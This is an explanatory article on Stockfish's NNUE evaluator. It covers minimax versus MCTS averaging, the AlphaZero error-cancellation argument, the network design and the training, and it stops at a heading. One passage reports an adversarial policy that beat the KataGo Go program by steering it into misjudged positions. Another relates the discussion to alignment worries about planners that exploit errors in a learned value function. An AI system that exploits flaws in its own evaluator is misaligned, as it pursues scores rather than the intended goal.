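# Stockfish NNUE: deep alpha-beta search over a small learned evaluator

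## How chess engines choose moves, and why averaging was thought to be needed

Stockfish is a free, open-source chess engine, a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. Tord Romstad, Marco Costalba and Joona Kiiski built it from Romstad's earlier engine Glaurung, and its first version appeared in November 2008. A community of volunteers now maintains it, and version 19 came out in September 2026. It is the strongest engine on the CCRL rating list that runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), and it has won every season of the Top Chess Engine Championship's main league since season 18 in 2020.

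Like nearly all chess programs, Stockfish has two main parts. A search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluator scores a position without looking ahead. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also used it. For most of Stockfish's history, its programmers wrote the evaluator by hand. Since July 2023, a small neural network has done all the evaluation.

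A learned evaluator makes mistakes that nobody can list in advance. The search compares the scores of a great many positions and, on its own side's turns, keeps the highest. When every score contains some error, the highest is more likely than the others to have an error in its favour. A search that maximizes over a learned score should therefore tend to favour positions that the evaluator overrates, and searching more positions gives it more of these to find. Silver, Hubert and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind gave a version of this argument in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) to explain why their program, AlphaZero, averages scores, yet Stockfish wins without averaging them.

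### Trees, leaves and scores

A game tree has the current position at its root. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each legal reply is a further branch from there. One move by one side is called a ply. Chess positions commonly offer thirty or more legal moves, so two plies can already lead to about a thousand positions, and no computer can follow every branch to the end of the game. An engine therefore has to stop early and use its evaluator to score the positions where it stops, which are called leaves.

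Engines traditionally give these scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In the match between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8, Silver and colleagues had Stockfish resign once its own score had stood at −900 centipawns, a deficit of roughly one queen, for ten consecutive moves. AlphaZero's network instead estimates the expected result of the game, counting a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1.

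Elo ratings, by contrast, measure whole players. A player rated d points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, with a draw counting as half a point. For a lead of 200 points the formula gives 76%, in line with the "about 75%" in *Truth From Zero* (2017), a blog essay on AlphaZero. AlphaZero won 28 games of that match and drew the other 72, a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 points.

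Once the leaves have scores, the engine combines them into a score for each earlier position using a rule called the backup. The classical backup is minimax, which takes the maximum of the scores below a position where we are to move and the minimum where the opponent is to move. Suppose we have three moves, A, B and C, the opponent has three replies to each, and the evaluator has scored the nine resulting positions from our point of view.

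| Our move | Scores after the three replies | Minimum | Plain average | Average over ten visits, eight of them to the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.3 |
| B | 2, 9, 9 | 2 | 6.67 | 3.4 |
| C | 6, 4, 7 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.5 |

Minimax gives A, B and C the values 3, 2 and 4, so it picks C. Plain averaging picks B because two of the replies to B raise its average, even though a competent opponent would never play them. The opponent plays the reply worth 2 instead, which leaves us two points worse off than with C.

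Plain averaging sometimes picks the same move as minimax. Hoffmann's university lecture slides, *Game Tree Search, Learning Architectures*, give an example using a tree of the same shape with the scores (3, 12, 8), (2, 4, 6) and (14, 5, 2). Both methods pick the first move, which averages 7.67, compared with 7 for the third. By contrast, a rule that considered only the best outcome would pick the third move for its 14, which Hoffmann says "would rely on the opponent to do something stupid". Averaging has a milder form of this fault because it gives weight to replies that the opponent has no reason to choose. Whether this changes the chosen move depends on the scores.

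Stockfish computes the minimax value by alpha-beta search, which skips branches that cannot affect the result.

### What Monte Carlo tree search averages

No serious engine takes plain averages. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows its tree one position at a time and returns to promising branches far more often than to poor ones. Each cycle starts at the root and walks down the tree. At every position, the search favors moves with few visits so far, a high probability from the network, and a high average score for the side to move. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it, scores it with the network, and updates the running average of every position along the path. If a position has an average of Q after n visits, a new score R changes the average to (nQ + R)/(n + 1).

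AlphaZero ran this cycle 800 times per move in its training games. In the match against Stockfish, it had a minute per move and examined about 80,000 positions a second, so it ran millions of cycles per move. When the search ended, it played the move with the most visits at the root, which is usually the move with the highest average.

The search also favors good moves on the opponent's turns, where "good" means good for the opponent. After B, it soon finds that the reply worth 2 is best for the opponent and sends most of its later visits there. In the last column of the table, the opponent's best reply to each move gets eight visits out of ten and the other two replies get one each. B falls from 6.67 to 3.4 while C falls only to 4.5, so the search now picks C, as minimax does. In this tree, the switch from B to C happens when the best reply gets more than five ninths of the visits. If its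 share approached 100%, the three averages would approach the minimax values of 3, 2 and 4.

*AlphaBeta is not as good as you think* (2025), a theoretical paper on algorithms for solving games, notes that MCTS is guaranteed to converge only in the limit of unlimited search, and that in bad cases the time it needs can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the tree. Minimax algorithms finish in at most exponential time and return an exact answer for the tree they were given. Early visits in MCTS also stay in the average permanently. If the network assigns a low probability to the reply worth 2, the search may spend a long time on the two replies worth 9 before it tries the refutation, and those 9s keep inflating B's score afterwards.

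Plaat sorts search methods by how they select branches, back up values and evaluate positions, and the 2017 versions of Stockfish and AlphaZero differed in all three. Stockfish 8 had a handcrafted evaluator and examined 70 million positions a second, nearly nine hundred times as many as AlphaZero. The two programs also ran on different hardware. Because of these differences, the match result could not show how much of AlphaZero's lead came from averaging.

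### The AlphaZero argument

Silver and colleagues had to explain how AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish by combining MCTS with a learned evaluator, since neither had produced the strongest chess programs up to 2017. Those programs had used alpha-beta search for at least four decades, and programs built on traditional MCTS had been much weaker. Earlier programs had also used neural networks to evaluate positions. KnightCap reached the level of a human master, Giraffe played about as well as an international master, and DeepChess reached strong grandmaster level. All three used alpha-beta search, but none could compete with engines whose handcrafted evaluators ran faster.

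Silver and colleagues give their explanation in one short paragraph of the paper's methods section, starting with the evaluator. Stockfish 8 scored a position by multiplying each of a list of features, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, by a weight and adding up the results. A deep network is non-linear, so the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. Silver and colleagues call this a much more powerful representation, but one that "may also introduce spurious approximation errors", meaning scores that are badly off for no reason a chess player would recognise.

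When MCTS backs up scores, it averages over these errors, which tend to cancel across a large subtree. Alpha-beta search instead backs up the single best or worst score at every step, which according to the paper carries the largest errors up to the root. Silver and colleagues conclude that MCTS may have allowed AlphaZero to combine its network effectively with a powerful search that uses no special knowledge of chess.

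Suppose that in the small tree the evaluator gives one reply to C a score of 4 when it is really worth 1. With correct scores, minimax would value C at 1 and choose A. With the faulty score, it values C at 4 and chooses C, so the full error of 3 points reaches the root. In the plain average, the same mistake raises C's value from 4.67 to 5.67, a third as much. In an average over thousands of leaves with unrelated errors, one bad score would hardly matter.

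Even in this small example, minimax does not carry every large error to the root. If the evaluator had scored one of the 9s after B at 20, nothing would change, because the opponent's minimum at B would still be 2. An error reaches the root only if it changes the value chosen at each comparison on the way up. MCTS, in turn, does not always average away much of an error. With eight visits out of ten on the reply that the evaluator overrates, the average for C is 4.5 instead of 2.1, so 2.4 points of the 3-point error remain. (In a real search, those visits would spread over many positions further down, and their errors could still cancel.) The uneven visits that keep MCTS from choosing B also make errors cancel less. Averaging protects best against errors when it is furthest from minimax, but that is also when replies that nobody would play mislead it most easily.

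Silver and colleagues hedged all of this explanation except the sentence about minimax. They wrote that the network "may" introduce such errors, that the errors "tend to" cancel, and that MCTS "may" be what makes the combination work. They also ran no experiment that tests the explanation in isolation, such as running AlphaZero's network with an alpha-beta search. They did measure how each program improved with more thinking time, and AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish. They took this to call into question the belief that alpha-beta search is inherently superior in chess. The evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports the stronger explanation in the methods section. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) announced the full evaluation of the program, which *Science* published in December 2018.

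Engine programmers noticed the passage early and mostly doubted it. Daniel Shawul, who writes the engine Scorpio, opened a forum thread about it titled *comparing minimax and averaging MCTS with alphabeta rollouts*. In his earlier tests, averaging had been about 700 Elo points weaker than a minimax backup in the same kind of tree search. He allowed that AlphaZero's policy network, which proposes probable moves, might make up for some of the gap. Gary Linscott found the passage interesting but noted that it came with hardly any justification.

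Another participant, Michel, suspected that minimax must also average "in some way", since deeper searches would otherwise not give more reliable scores. Shawul answered that it does not, because the root receives the score of a single leaf, and one more ply of depth can turn a winning score into a losing one. He is right about the arithmetic, but Michel's observation still needs explaining, because deeper minimax search does help in chess and the AlphaZero passage alone gives no reason to expect that. Michel also proposed testing the question by putting the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open engine modelled on AlphaZero, under an alpha-beta search and playing it against Leela's own MCTS.

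### From a hedged explanation to a general claim

In the 2017 passage, Silver and colleagues offered a possible reason for one program's success. That reason could be sound even if another program did just as well with minimax, say because its evaluator made smaller errors or its search caught them. The passage easily leads to a much stronger claim, which they did not make: that search over a learned evaluator *needs* averaging, because minimax carries the evaluator's largest errors to the root. One strong engine that runs minimax over a learned evaluator is a serious problem for this averaging claim.

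No one seems to have made the claim in this form. The closest arguments come from work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Several writers there consider an agent whose planner searches for the plan that a learned value function rates highest. They argue that the planner will find plans that the value function rates highly by mistake. This is the general form of the Stockfish puzzle, but the proposed remedies differ. Some writers want value functions that hold up against adversarial inputs. Others hope for agents that understand the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest of several uncertain estimates to be too high, and avoid search methods that are prone to it. Another suggestion is to avoid building such planners at all. None of these proposals relies on averaging over a tree to make the search safe, so the averaging claim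 is best treated as an extension of the AlphaZero argument.

### Exploitation by search and by an opponent

"Exploiting an evaluator's errors" can mean two things, and we may learn little about one from evidence about the other. In exploitation by search, the engine's own search steers towards positions because the evaluator overrates them. This can happen against a weak opponent, or when the engine analyses a position with no opponent at all. The AlphaZero passage is about this kind. In exploitation by an opponent, another player finds a kind of position that the engine misjudges and steers the game towards it.

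Averaging helps much less against an opponent like this. Errors cancel only if they differ from one position to the next, and an opponent with a reliable trick has found positions where the evaluator keeps making the same error. If the evaluator overrates all three positions after C by 3 points, the minimum and the average are both 3 points too high.

The best-known case comes from Go. KataGo is a superhuman Go program that follows the AlphaZero pattern, with a deep network and MCTS. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that researchers trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at search settings strong enough for superhuman play, although it was not good at Go in general. One of its methods was to lead KataGo into building a circular group of stones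 that KataGo evaluated as safe but the adversary could capture.

KataGo lost despite its averaging, but this hardly weakens the narrower argument of 2017, which was about scattered errors that a search finds by itself. Stockfish's victories over other engines are evidence that its search does not keep running into its evaluator's mistakes, since a search that did so would lose to rivals of similar strength. They are much weaker evidence of how Stockfish would fare against a player trained only to beat it.

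## The evaluation network and its incremental updates

How far an evaluator's mistakes can mislead a search depends on the kind of mistakes it makes, and therefore on how it works. Stockfish's network has an unusual shape, with millions of weights in its first layer and very few in the rest. A single chess move changes only a few of the first layer's inputs, so the engine updates that layer's previous result instead of recomputing it. Programmers call this type of network NNUE, for efficiently updatable neural network.

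### A design from shogi

Yu Nasu invented NNUE for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. *EUNN* (Nasu, 2018) reports that most of the top shogi programs of the time used a method that spread after the Bonanza program's source code was released in 2009. Such a program stores a weight for each possible arrangement of a king and two other pieces, and adds up the weights of all the arrangements on the board to score a position. After a move, it subtracts the weights that involve the moved piece on its old square and adds those for its new square. This gives the same score as a full recount with far less work.

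The method is limited because it is linear, like Stockfish 8's evaluator, so an arrangement adds the same amount to the score whatever else is on the board. Neural networks don't have this limit, but they were slow. Most shogi programs with large networks ran them on GPUs, in batches of many positions. Even so, AlphaZero, which had special hardware, was the only one Nasu knew of that matched the best programs.

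Nasu wanted a non-linear evaluator that ran on a CPU, one position at a time, as fast as the old table-based evaluators. Those evaluators spent most of their time fetching weights from scattered memory addresses. His network reads its weights in long consecutive runs, which leaves time for the extra arithmetic. He chose the network's size so that a program could search as many positions per second as before. His paper describes the design but reports no experiments, and it refers readers to the then-upcoming World Computer Shogi Championship for evidence of the program's strength.

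In 2019 Hisayori Noda, who writes as Nodchip, put such a network into Stockfish 10 as a proof of concept. The Stockfish team announced in August 2020 that the official code had included it since August 6.

### From the board to a score

The first chess version kept Nasu's layout almost unchanged. The Chessprogramming wiki page *Stockfish NNUE* describes the steps, largely in an explanation by the programmer Ronald de Man.

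The network receives each position twice, once from each king's point of view. Each input, or feature, is a yes-or-no fact that combines the square of one side's king with the type and square of one other piece, such as "my king is on e1 and my pawn is on e2". The king can be on any of 64 squares, and the other piece can be any of 10 types (five per side) on any of 64 squares. One unused slot per king square is left over from shogi, so there are 64 × (64 × 10 + 1) = 41,024 features for each side. The starting position has 30 pieces besides the kings, so 30 features are on for each side and the other 40,994 are off.

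Every feature has its own column of 256 weights. To build White's accumulator, the engine starts with 256 fixed numbers, called biases, and adds the columns of the 30 active features. It builds Black's accumulator from the same columns, with the board rotated so that Black's pieces count as "mine". This step needs no multiplication because each feature's value is either 1 (active) or 0 (inactive).

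The engine then joins the two accumulators, with the side to move first, and clips the resulting 512 values to the range 0 to 127. To compute each of the next layer's 32 values, it multiplies the 512 clipped values by 512 weights, adds up the products and a bias, divides by 64 and clips again. Another layer computes 32 new values from these in the same way. Finally, the engine multiplies those by 32 weights, adds up the products and a bias, and divides by 16 to get the score.

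Clipping each accumulator value to the range 0 to 127 makes the network non-linear, so the effect of one piece depends on the others. Suppose that one value is 110 and adding a knight raises it by 40. The clipped value rises by only 17, from 110 to 127. If the value had been −60, the knight would not have changed the clipped value, because −60 and −20 both clip to 0.

Goucher (2021) notes in *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* that the network has no inputs for castling rights, en passant or most of the rules on draws. Two positions that differ only in castling rights therefore get the same score, even when castling matters. Stockfish accounted for the fifty-move rule outside the network, by shrinking the score towards zero as the limit approached, and left most of the other gaps to the search.

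### What a move costs

When White plays the pawn from e2 to e4, one feature in White's accumulator goes off ("my king is on e1 and my pawn is on e2") and one goes on (the same with e4). Two matching features change in Black's accumulator. Nasu's formula for the update, where v is an accumulator, p the old position and q the new one, is

v(q) = v(p) − (columns of features that went off) + (columns of features that came on).

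A capture changes three features per side, because the captured piece is also removed. The 2020 network needs the following arithmetic when there are thirty non-king pieces on the board.

| Task | Operations |
|---|---|
| Build both accumulators from nothing | 30 × 256 × 2 = 15,360 additions |
| Update both after a quiet non-king move | 2 × 256 × 2 = 1,024 additions or subtractions |
| Update both after a non-king capture | 3 × 256 × 2 = 1,536 additions or subtractions |
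| Update both after a quiet king move | 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions |
| Compute the later layers | 512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440 multiplications |

King moves take more computation because every feature on one side includes that side's king. If White's king steps from e1 to f1, all thirty of White's active features turn off and thirty others turn on, so the engine has to rebuild White's accumulator. Black's doesn't change, because the 2020 features leave out the enemy king. A quiet king move therefore takes 7.5 times as many additions as any other quiet move. The extra work is acceptable because most moves in a search are not king moves.

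Incremental updates reduce the work on the accumulators by a factor of 15, but they reduce the work of the whole evaluation much less, because the later layers need 17,440 multiplications either way. Counting each addition or multiplication as one operation, the total falls from 32,800 to 18,464. The saving in time is somewhat larger, because a common type of CPU instruction handles 16 of the first layer's numbers at once but 32 of the smaller numbers in the later layers. By this rough count, which ignores memory, rebuilding the accumulators for every position would make an evaluation take about two and a half times as long.

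Skipping the features that are off saves far more computation. An ordinary matrix multiplication would go through all 41,024 columns for each side, over a thousand times as many as the thirty whose features are on.

### Why depth-first search suits the network

Alpha-beta search is normally depth-first. It follows one line of moves down the tree, then takes back the last move and tries another. Each new position is therefore one move away from a position whose accumulators the engine already has. When the search takes a move back, the engine can reverse the additions or return to a stored copy. The two accumulators of the 2020 network together hold 512 two-byte numbers, so copies for a line forty plies deep take about 40 kilobytes.

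AlphaZero's search would benefit less from incremental updates because the next leaf it evaluates can be far from the last one, although it could store an accumulator with every position in the tree.

Pruning also favours an evaluator that scores each position with little delay. Alpha-beta search often needs one position's score before deciding whether to look at the next, so it cannot easily collect hundreds of positions and score them together. Nasu says NNUE combines well with minimax searches that prune because its delay per position is short. A GPU does not help because, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, handing it such a small job takes too long for the speeds the engine needs.

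### Whole numbers and rounding

All of this arithmetic uses whole numbers, which is called quantization. The first layer has 16-bit weights, and the later layers have 8-bit weights, each of which can take only 256 values. In the forum thread *256 in NNUE?* (2021), the engine programmer H. G. Muller guessed that the choice came from trial and error, guided by what the hardware could do. He pointed out that the engine never has to multiply the first layer's weights, so wider numbers require less extra computation there.

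The updates are exact because they use whole numbers. In floating-point arithmetic, each addition can leave a small rounding error, and over many updates an accumulator could drift from its correct value. Integer additions and subtractions cancel exactly, so a position has the same accumulators whichever moves led to it.

Quantization makes the network less precise. Rounding a weight to one of 256 values slightly shifts every score that depends on it. The divisions by 64 and 16 also discard remainders, so positions with slightly different sums can get the same score. For Stockfish 19, the developers introduced quantization-aware training, which accounts for this rounding as the weights are being learned.

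### How the network grew

The design has changed many times since 2020, and up to 2025 the main trend was a wider first layer. The site Next Chess Move reprints the developers' notes on each change, under the heading *Dev Builds* and the date.

| Version | Features per side | Accumulator values per side | First-layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 41,024 | 256 | 10.5 million |
| May 2021 | 45,056 | 512 | 23.1 million |
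| August 2021 | 22,528 | 1,024 | 23.1 million |
| May 2023 (SFNNv6) | 22,528 | 1,536 | 34.6 million |
| SFNNv7 | 22,528 | 2,048 | 46.1 million |
| 2025, before threat inputs | 22,528 | 3,072 | 69.2 million |

The last column is the product of the two before it.

The May 2021 version changed the width and also replaced the single set of later layers with eight sets (Sobczyk, 2021, *Dev Builds » 20210518-1606*). The engine chooses a set by the number of pieces on the board, using one for 29 to 32 pieces, the next for 25 to 28, and so on. It can therefore weigh the same accumulator differently in an opening and an endgame. Having eight sets adds almost no computing time because the engine computes only one per position, though the new network as a whole was 15 to 20% slower than the old one.

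Sobczyk also connected the features directly to the output, bypassing the small layers. Each feature now has its own learned value, initialized to the traditional value of the piece. He added this connection because the earlier network scored positions too close to zero when one side was far ahead in material. Stockfish had previously used the old handcrafted evaluator for these unbalanced positions.

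Three months later, Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005*, halved the number of features by mirroring the board whenever a king stood on the left half, so that the king was always on the e to h files. This let him double the width of the accumulator without changing the number of first-layer weights. He also cut the next layer from 16 values to 8 to limit the loss of speed, and noted with some surprise that this hardly harmed the engine's strength.

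Next Chess Move's *Update NNUE architecture to SFNNv7 with larger L1 size of 2048* records one of the later increases in size. Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, a source file from 2025, gives the widest version in the table, with 3,072 accumulator values per side followed by layers of 15 and 32 values, still in eight sets. At that width, incremental updates save much more work than they did in 2020. The features have included both kings since 2021, so a full board has 32 active features per side. Building both accumulators from scratch takes 32 × 3,072 × 2 = 196,608 additions, compared with 12,288 to update them after a quiet non-king move.

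Stockfish has a second way to save work, which reduces how much wider layers slow it down. After clipping, many of the accumulator's values are 0, and multiplying by 0 adds nothing to the next layer. Since *Stockfish 16* (2023), the engine has skipped these multiplications.

In November 2025, the developers added a new set of input features called threat inputs, which Chris Bao (sscg13, 2025) describes in *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*. Each one represents a piece on a particular square attacking another piece on a particular square. Previously, the small later layers had to derive attacks, such as a bishop attacking a rook, from the positions of individual pieces. The first layer now receives this information directly. Developers of the engines Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess had tried the idea first. Stockfish's version took over half a year of work and was released in Stockfish 18 in early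 2026.

Threat inputs add work to each update because a move changes which pieces attack which. The moved piece attacks different pieces and is attacked by different ones, and it may open or block a line for a rook, bishop or queen. In the thread *Stockfish TI is coming* (2025), de Man wrote that the change slows the engine but that the more accurate evaluation makes up for this given enough time. The developers have since removed some of the threat inputs. In *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*, sscg13 (2026) removed attacks on kings, which made the network 13 megabytes smaller and saved about 0.8 feature updates per accumulator update.

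Anematode (2026) next added features for a pawn that blocks another pawn by standing directly in front of it (*Dev Builds » 20260402-1832*). The Stockfish team's September release announcement, *Stockfish 19* (2026), lists new pawn-pair features and the removal of redundant threat features, and calls the current design SFNNv16.

The first layer has probably become narrower again. In the forum thread *Threat inputs and engine eval stability* (2026), Bao compared two sizes of network with threat inputs, one of about 100 megabytes and one of 300. He guessed that their first layers were 1,024 and 3,072 wide, and expected the larger network to play much worse. If the developers followed their own data, they narrowed the layer to accommodate better inputs.

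### Size and speed next to Leela's networks

Stockfish's network is not especially small by number of weights. The first layer of the 2025 network had more than a third as many parameters as BT4, which has 191.3 million and was Leela Chess Zero's strongest network when the project published *Transformer Progress* (2024).

BT4 and the Stockfish networks differ mainly in how much arithmetic they do per position. BT4 needs 7.613 billion operations. After a quiet move, the 2020 Stockfish network needs about 18,500, or 36,000 if we count each multiplication and its addition separately, so BT4 does between 200,000 and 400,000 times as much work. The 2025 network needs roughly 105,000 operations, made up of 12,288 updates and at most 6,144 × 15 multiplications in the next layer, which is still about 70,000 times fewer than BT4.

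BT4 applies most of its weights to each of the 64 squares, so each weight takes part in about forty operations per position on average. The 2020 Stockfish network, by contrast, uses at most 15,360 of its 10.5 million first-layer weights to build both accumulators. It works much like a very large lookup table followed by a small calculation, and in that respect it still resembles Bonanza's evaluator.

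Goucher put Stockfish's speed at about 100 million positions per second with the handcrafted evaluator and 50 million with the 2020 network, compared with 40,000 for Leela. By the time of *Stockfish 18* (2026), the engine could search over 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware. These figures come from different machines, and Leela normally runs on GPUs, so they show only the rough scale of the difference.

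### Does a small network make smaller errors?

In their 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues linked "spurious" errors to the power of deep non-linear networks. Most existing measurements suggest that Stockfish's small network makes such errors too, though there are some reasons to think it is too small to do so.

The number formats do little to prevent evaluation errors far larger than any that matter in chess. In the two hidden layers of the 2020 network, the engine divides by 64 after multiplying, so a stored weight of 64 stands for 1 and an 8-bit weight can at most double the value it multiplies. But each layer adds up many such products. If all 32 values before the output and all the final weights were 127, the score would be 32 × 127 × 127 / 16 = 32,258 before the bias. Even if a pawn were worth 300 of these units, that would be a lead of more than a hundred pawns.

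A quiet non-king move swaps one of the thirty columns in each accumulator for another, and only a few clipping steps follow, so neighbouring positions may tend to share much of their error. Minimax compares positions, so an error that raises all their scores equally does not change its choice. A simple network may produce fewer of the errors that can change it, which raise one score above the rest. This is a conjecture. A small network also has less room for exceptions, so it may misjudge a whole class of positions in the same way.

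The flaw that Sobczyk corrected in 2021 was of this second kind. A network that scores every large material lead too close to zero undervalues winning positions and overvalues losing ones, so a search could give up too much material for too little in return. He fixed this by adding a path around the small layers.

As for size alone, the clearest measurement comes from Xu (2023), in *Dev Builds » 20230531-0651*, who widened the first layer from 1,024 to 1,536 values. When both versions searched 25,000 positions per move, the wider one was about 27 Elo points stronger. It failed the test at short time limits, where its lower speed mattered most, and passed at very long ones. The larger network thus judged positions better, and its only measured disadvantage was its speed. (Xu also trained it anew, so width may not account for the whole gain.)

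In *Neural Network 1536 vs 2560* on GitHub, a user matched a network with 1,536 values against one with 2,560, in games with one second per player. The two scored almost exactly the same on a machine running at half load. In an earlier match on a slower machine, the smaller network had won by 23 points, but the user then realised that he had overloaded the processor.

In August 2026, a new training method again affected accuracy and speed differently, this time without changing the network's size. The new network had fewer zeros for the engine to skip, about 50 to 52% compared with over 60% before (tony, 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620*). It was slightly weaker than the old network in short games, about equal when the limit was on positions searched instead of time, and stronger at very long time limits.

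Until 2026, Stockfish also used a much smaller second network, with 128 accumulator values, for positions with a large material difference. Anematode (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632*, measured a 2.5% slowdown without it, but the engine lost less strength than that slowdown should cause. This suggested that the small network's poorer evaluations had been weakening the engine's play.

In a related dispute, Aaron Munn, who had trained his own network for a version of Stockfish 16.1, reported in the January 2026 forum thread that threat inputs made its scores far less stable. If so, better inputs could come with more erratic errors. Bao suspected a fault in Munn's code and replied that most people consider stability a meaningless measure, partly because a search that averages will look stable by default. Munn did not post the code that would have settled the matter.

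All of these tests measure game results, but an engine can win more games while its worst errors stay as bad as before. To measure those errors, someone would have to train networks of several widths on the same data, score the same positions with each, and compare the scores with exact results or much deeper searches to find each network's largest mistakes.

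## How the network is trained and how changes are accepted

Stockfish's developers first train a candidate network to reproduce the scores that a deeper search or a larger network gives to billions of positions. They then test whether the engine wins more games with the candidate than with the current network. Training penalizes every error on the training positions, even those a search would never reach, but an error affects the test only if it changes the result of a game.

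### From games to training positions

A training example contains a position from a game between computers, the teacher's score for it, the move the teacher preferred and the result of the game. In 2020 the examples came from games Stockfish played against itself, with some random moves for variety. In *Pytorch NNUE training*, Linscott mentions a training set of two billion positions that Stockfish had searched to a depth of 5.

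The trainer skips positions where the king is in check or the teacher's preferred move is a capture, which removes 20 to 40% of the data. If material is level but White can take an undefended queen, for example, the teacher's score already includes the capture, so the network would have to detect the tactic from the placement of pieces to match it. The engine's search does this much better. In play, a short extra search of captures (the quiescence search) handles most such cases, so the network can specialise in calm positions.

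When the developers experimented with training on the unfiltered positions, the networks were roughly 100 Elo points weaker. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) similarly reports that with tactically unstable positions in the data, errors stayed much larger and training sometimes failed to converge. Linmiao Xu later used a stricter filter, which he describes in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221221-0614* (2022). He ran a depth-6 search on about half of the previous dataset and removed every position where either of the two best moves was a capture.

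Search can begin to exploit the network's errors during this preparation. Jonathan Kreuzer, who trains networks for his own engine, wrote in Linscott's thread that he had used a capture search to find calm positions, with his network judging which captures were good. The search kept making strange captures that the network rated highly, and training on the game results reinforced this. He now uses his old evaluator for that step.

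### The target and the loss

The teacher's score is precise but includes the teacher's mistakes. The result of the game doesn't depend on anyone's evaluation, but it is noisy because either side may have blundered later. The trainer therefore mixes the two using a weight λ, where λ = 1 counts only the teacher's score and λ = 0 counts only the result. Xu's 2022 recipe lowered λ steadily from 1 to 0.75 during training. His recipe a month later, described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230123-0601* (2023), ended with λ at 0.7 and skipped the first 28 plies of every game.

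Before mixing, the trainer converts scores to expected results between 0 (loss) and 1 (win). The trainer's source file *lightning module* contains the formula. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a score x becomes

E(x) = ½ × [1 + σ((x − a)/b) − σ((−x − a)/b)].

The first σ estimates the chance of winning and the second the chance of losing. The constant a is the score at which a win has a 50% chance, and b sets how quickly the chances change around it. The target T and the loss are then

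T = λ × E(teacher's score) + (1 − λ) × result,

loss = |T − E(network's score)|^2.5.

Take a position that the teacher scores at 300 and the network at 150, from a game that the side to move went on to win. For illustration, let a and b both be 300 and λ be 0.75. (The trainer can use different constants for the teacher and the network.)

- The teacher's score becomes ½ × (1 + 0.500 − 0.119) = 0.690.
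- The network's score becomes ½ × (1 + 0.378 − 0.182) = 0.598.
- The target is 0.75 × 0.690 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.768.
- The loss is |0.768 − 0.598|^2.5, or about 0.012.

If the game had ended in a draw, the target would have been 0.643 and the loss only 0.0004. The trainer averages the loss over a batch of thousands of positions, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces this average, and moves on to the next batch.

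The developers chose the exponent by trial and error. In the 2026 forum thread *why is mean-squared-error used as a NNUE loss function*, Sobczyk says that early Stockfish networks used cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicting probabilities. The developers then switched to squared error and finally to an exponent of 2.5, because "it's just whatever works in practice".

Matthijs Tijink, who started the thread, pointed out that squared error does little to correct the network when it is wildly wrong. The curve E is almost flat at extreme scores, so a small change in the score there barely changes the loss. The same is true of the power 2.5. If the network had scored the example position at −2,000 instead of 150, the error would be far worse, but a small change in the score would change the loss only about a tenth as much. This matters for the AlphaZero argument because training only weakly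 corrects some of the errors that Silver and colleagues worried about most.

Cross-entropy corrects the network's largest errors more strongly than squared error does. Cosmo Bobak tried it in a different engine, and the resulting network was about 6 Elo points weaker than one trained with squared error. Either those errors seldom affected games, or correcting them made the network less accurate on other positions.

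The trainer also has an optional setting that raises the loss when the network's score is too high for the side to move. A network trained this way tends to score positions low for the side to move, and therefore high for the opponent, whose move led to the leaf position. The setting therefore does not guard against overrating the positions a player chooses.

### From Stockfish's own searches to Leela's scores

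The teacher has changed since 2020, and the amount of data has grown enormously.

| Version | Who scored the positions | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First official network, August 2020 | Stockfish, by searches of moderate depth | Millions |
| Stockfish 14, 2021 | Leela and Stockfish | Billions from each |
| Stockfish 18, early 2026 | Leela | Over 100 billion |
| Stockfish 19, September 2026 | A strong Leela network, which rescored all of them | Hundreds of billions |

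The table is based on the Stockfish team's release announcements. The teacher changed on 14 June 2021, when Stockfish adopted its first default network trained on data from Leela's self-play games. The same day, in *The importance of open data* (2021), Leela Chess Zero welcomed the network as the first result of the two projects' cooperation.

For the 2022 network, Xu added about 9.5 billion positions from two months of Leela's games and corrected some of Leela's scores with tablebases, which hold exact results for positions of up to seven pieces. He also removed the positions where castling was still possible. Stockfish 15.1 extended the training data to Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares, and the Stockfish announcement reports the largest gains in that form of the game.

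More training data brings diminishing returns. In the 2022 thread *Leela data worth +20 elo*, Sobczyk estimated that the architecture of the time needed about 4 billion positions to stop overfitting (learning quirks of the training set), and that all data beyond that was worth 2 or 3 Elo points.

Better training scores don't always produce a stronger network either. When Linscott trained a network from scratch on scores from depth-20 searches, it was far weaker than one trained on depth-5 scores. He concluded that the deeper scores were too hard for the network to learn. A deep search may find a win that no feature of the position indicates, and to a small network such a score is just noise. Similarly, according to the trainer's guide, *Basic training procedure (train.py)*, Leela's data works better for retraining a network that has already learned from shallow Stockfish searches than for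 training one from scratch.

### Did averaging train the evaluator?

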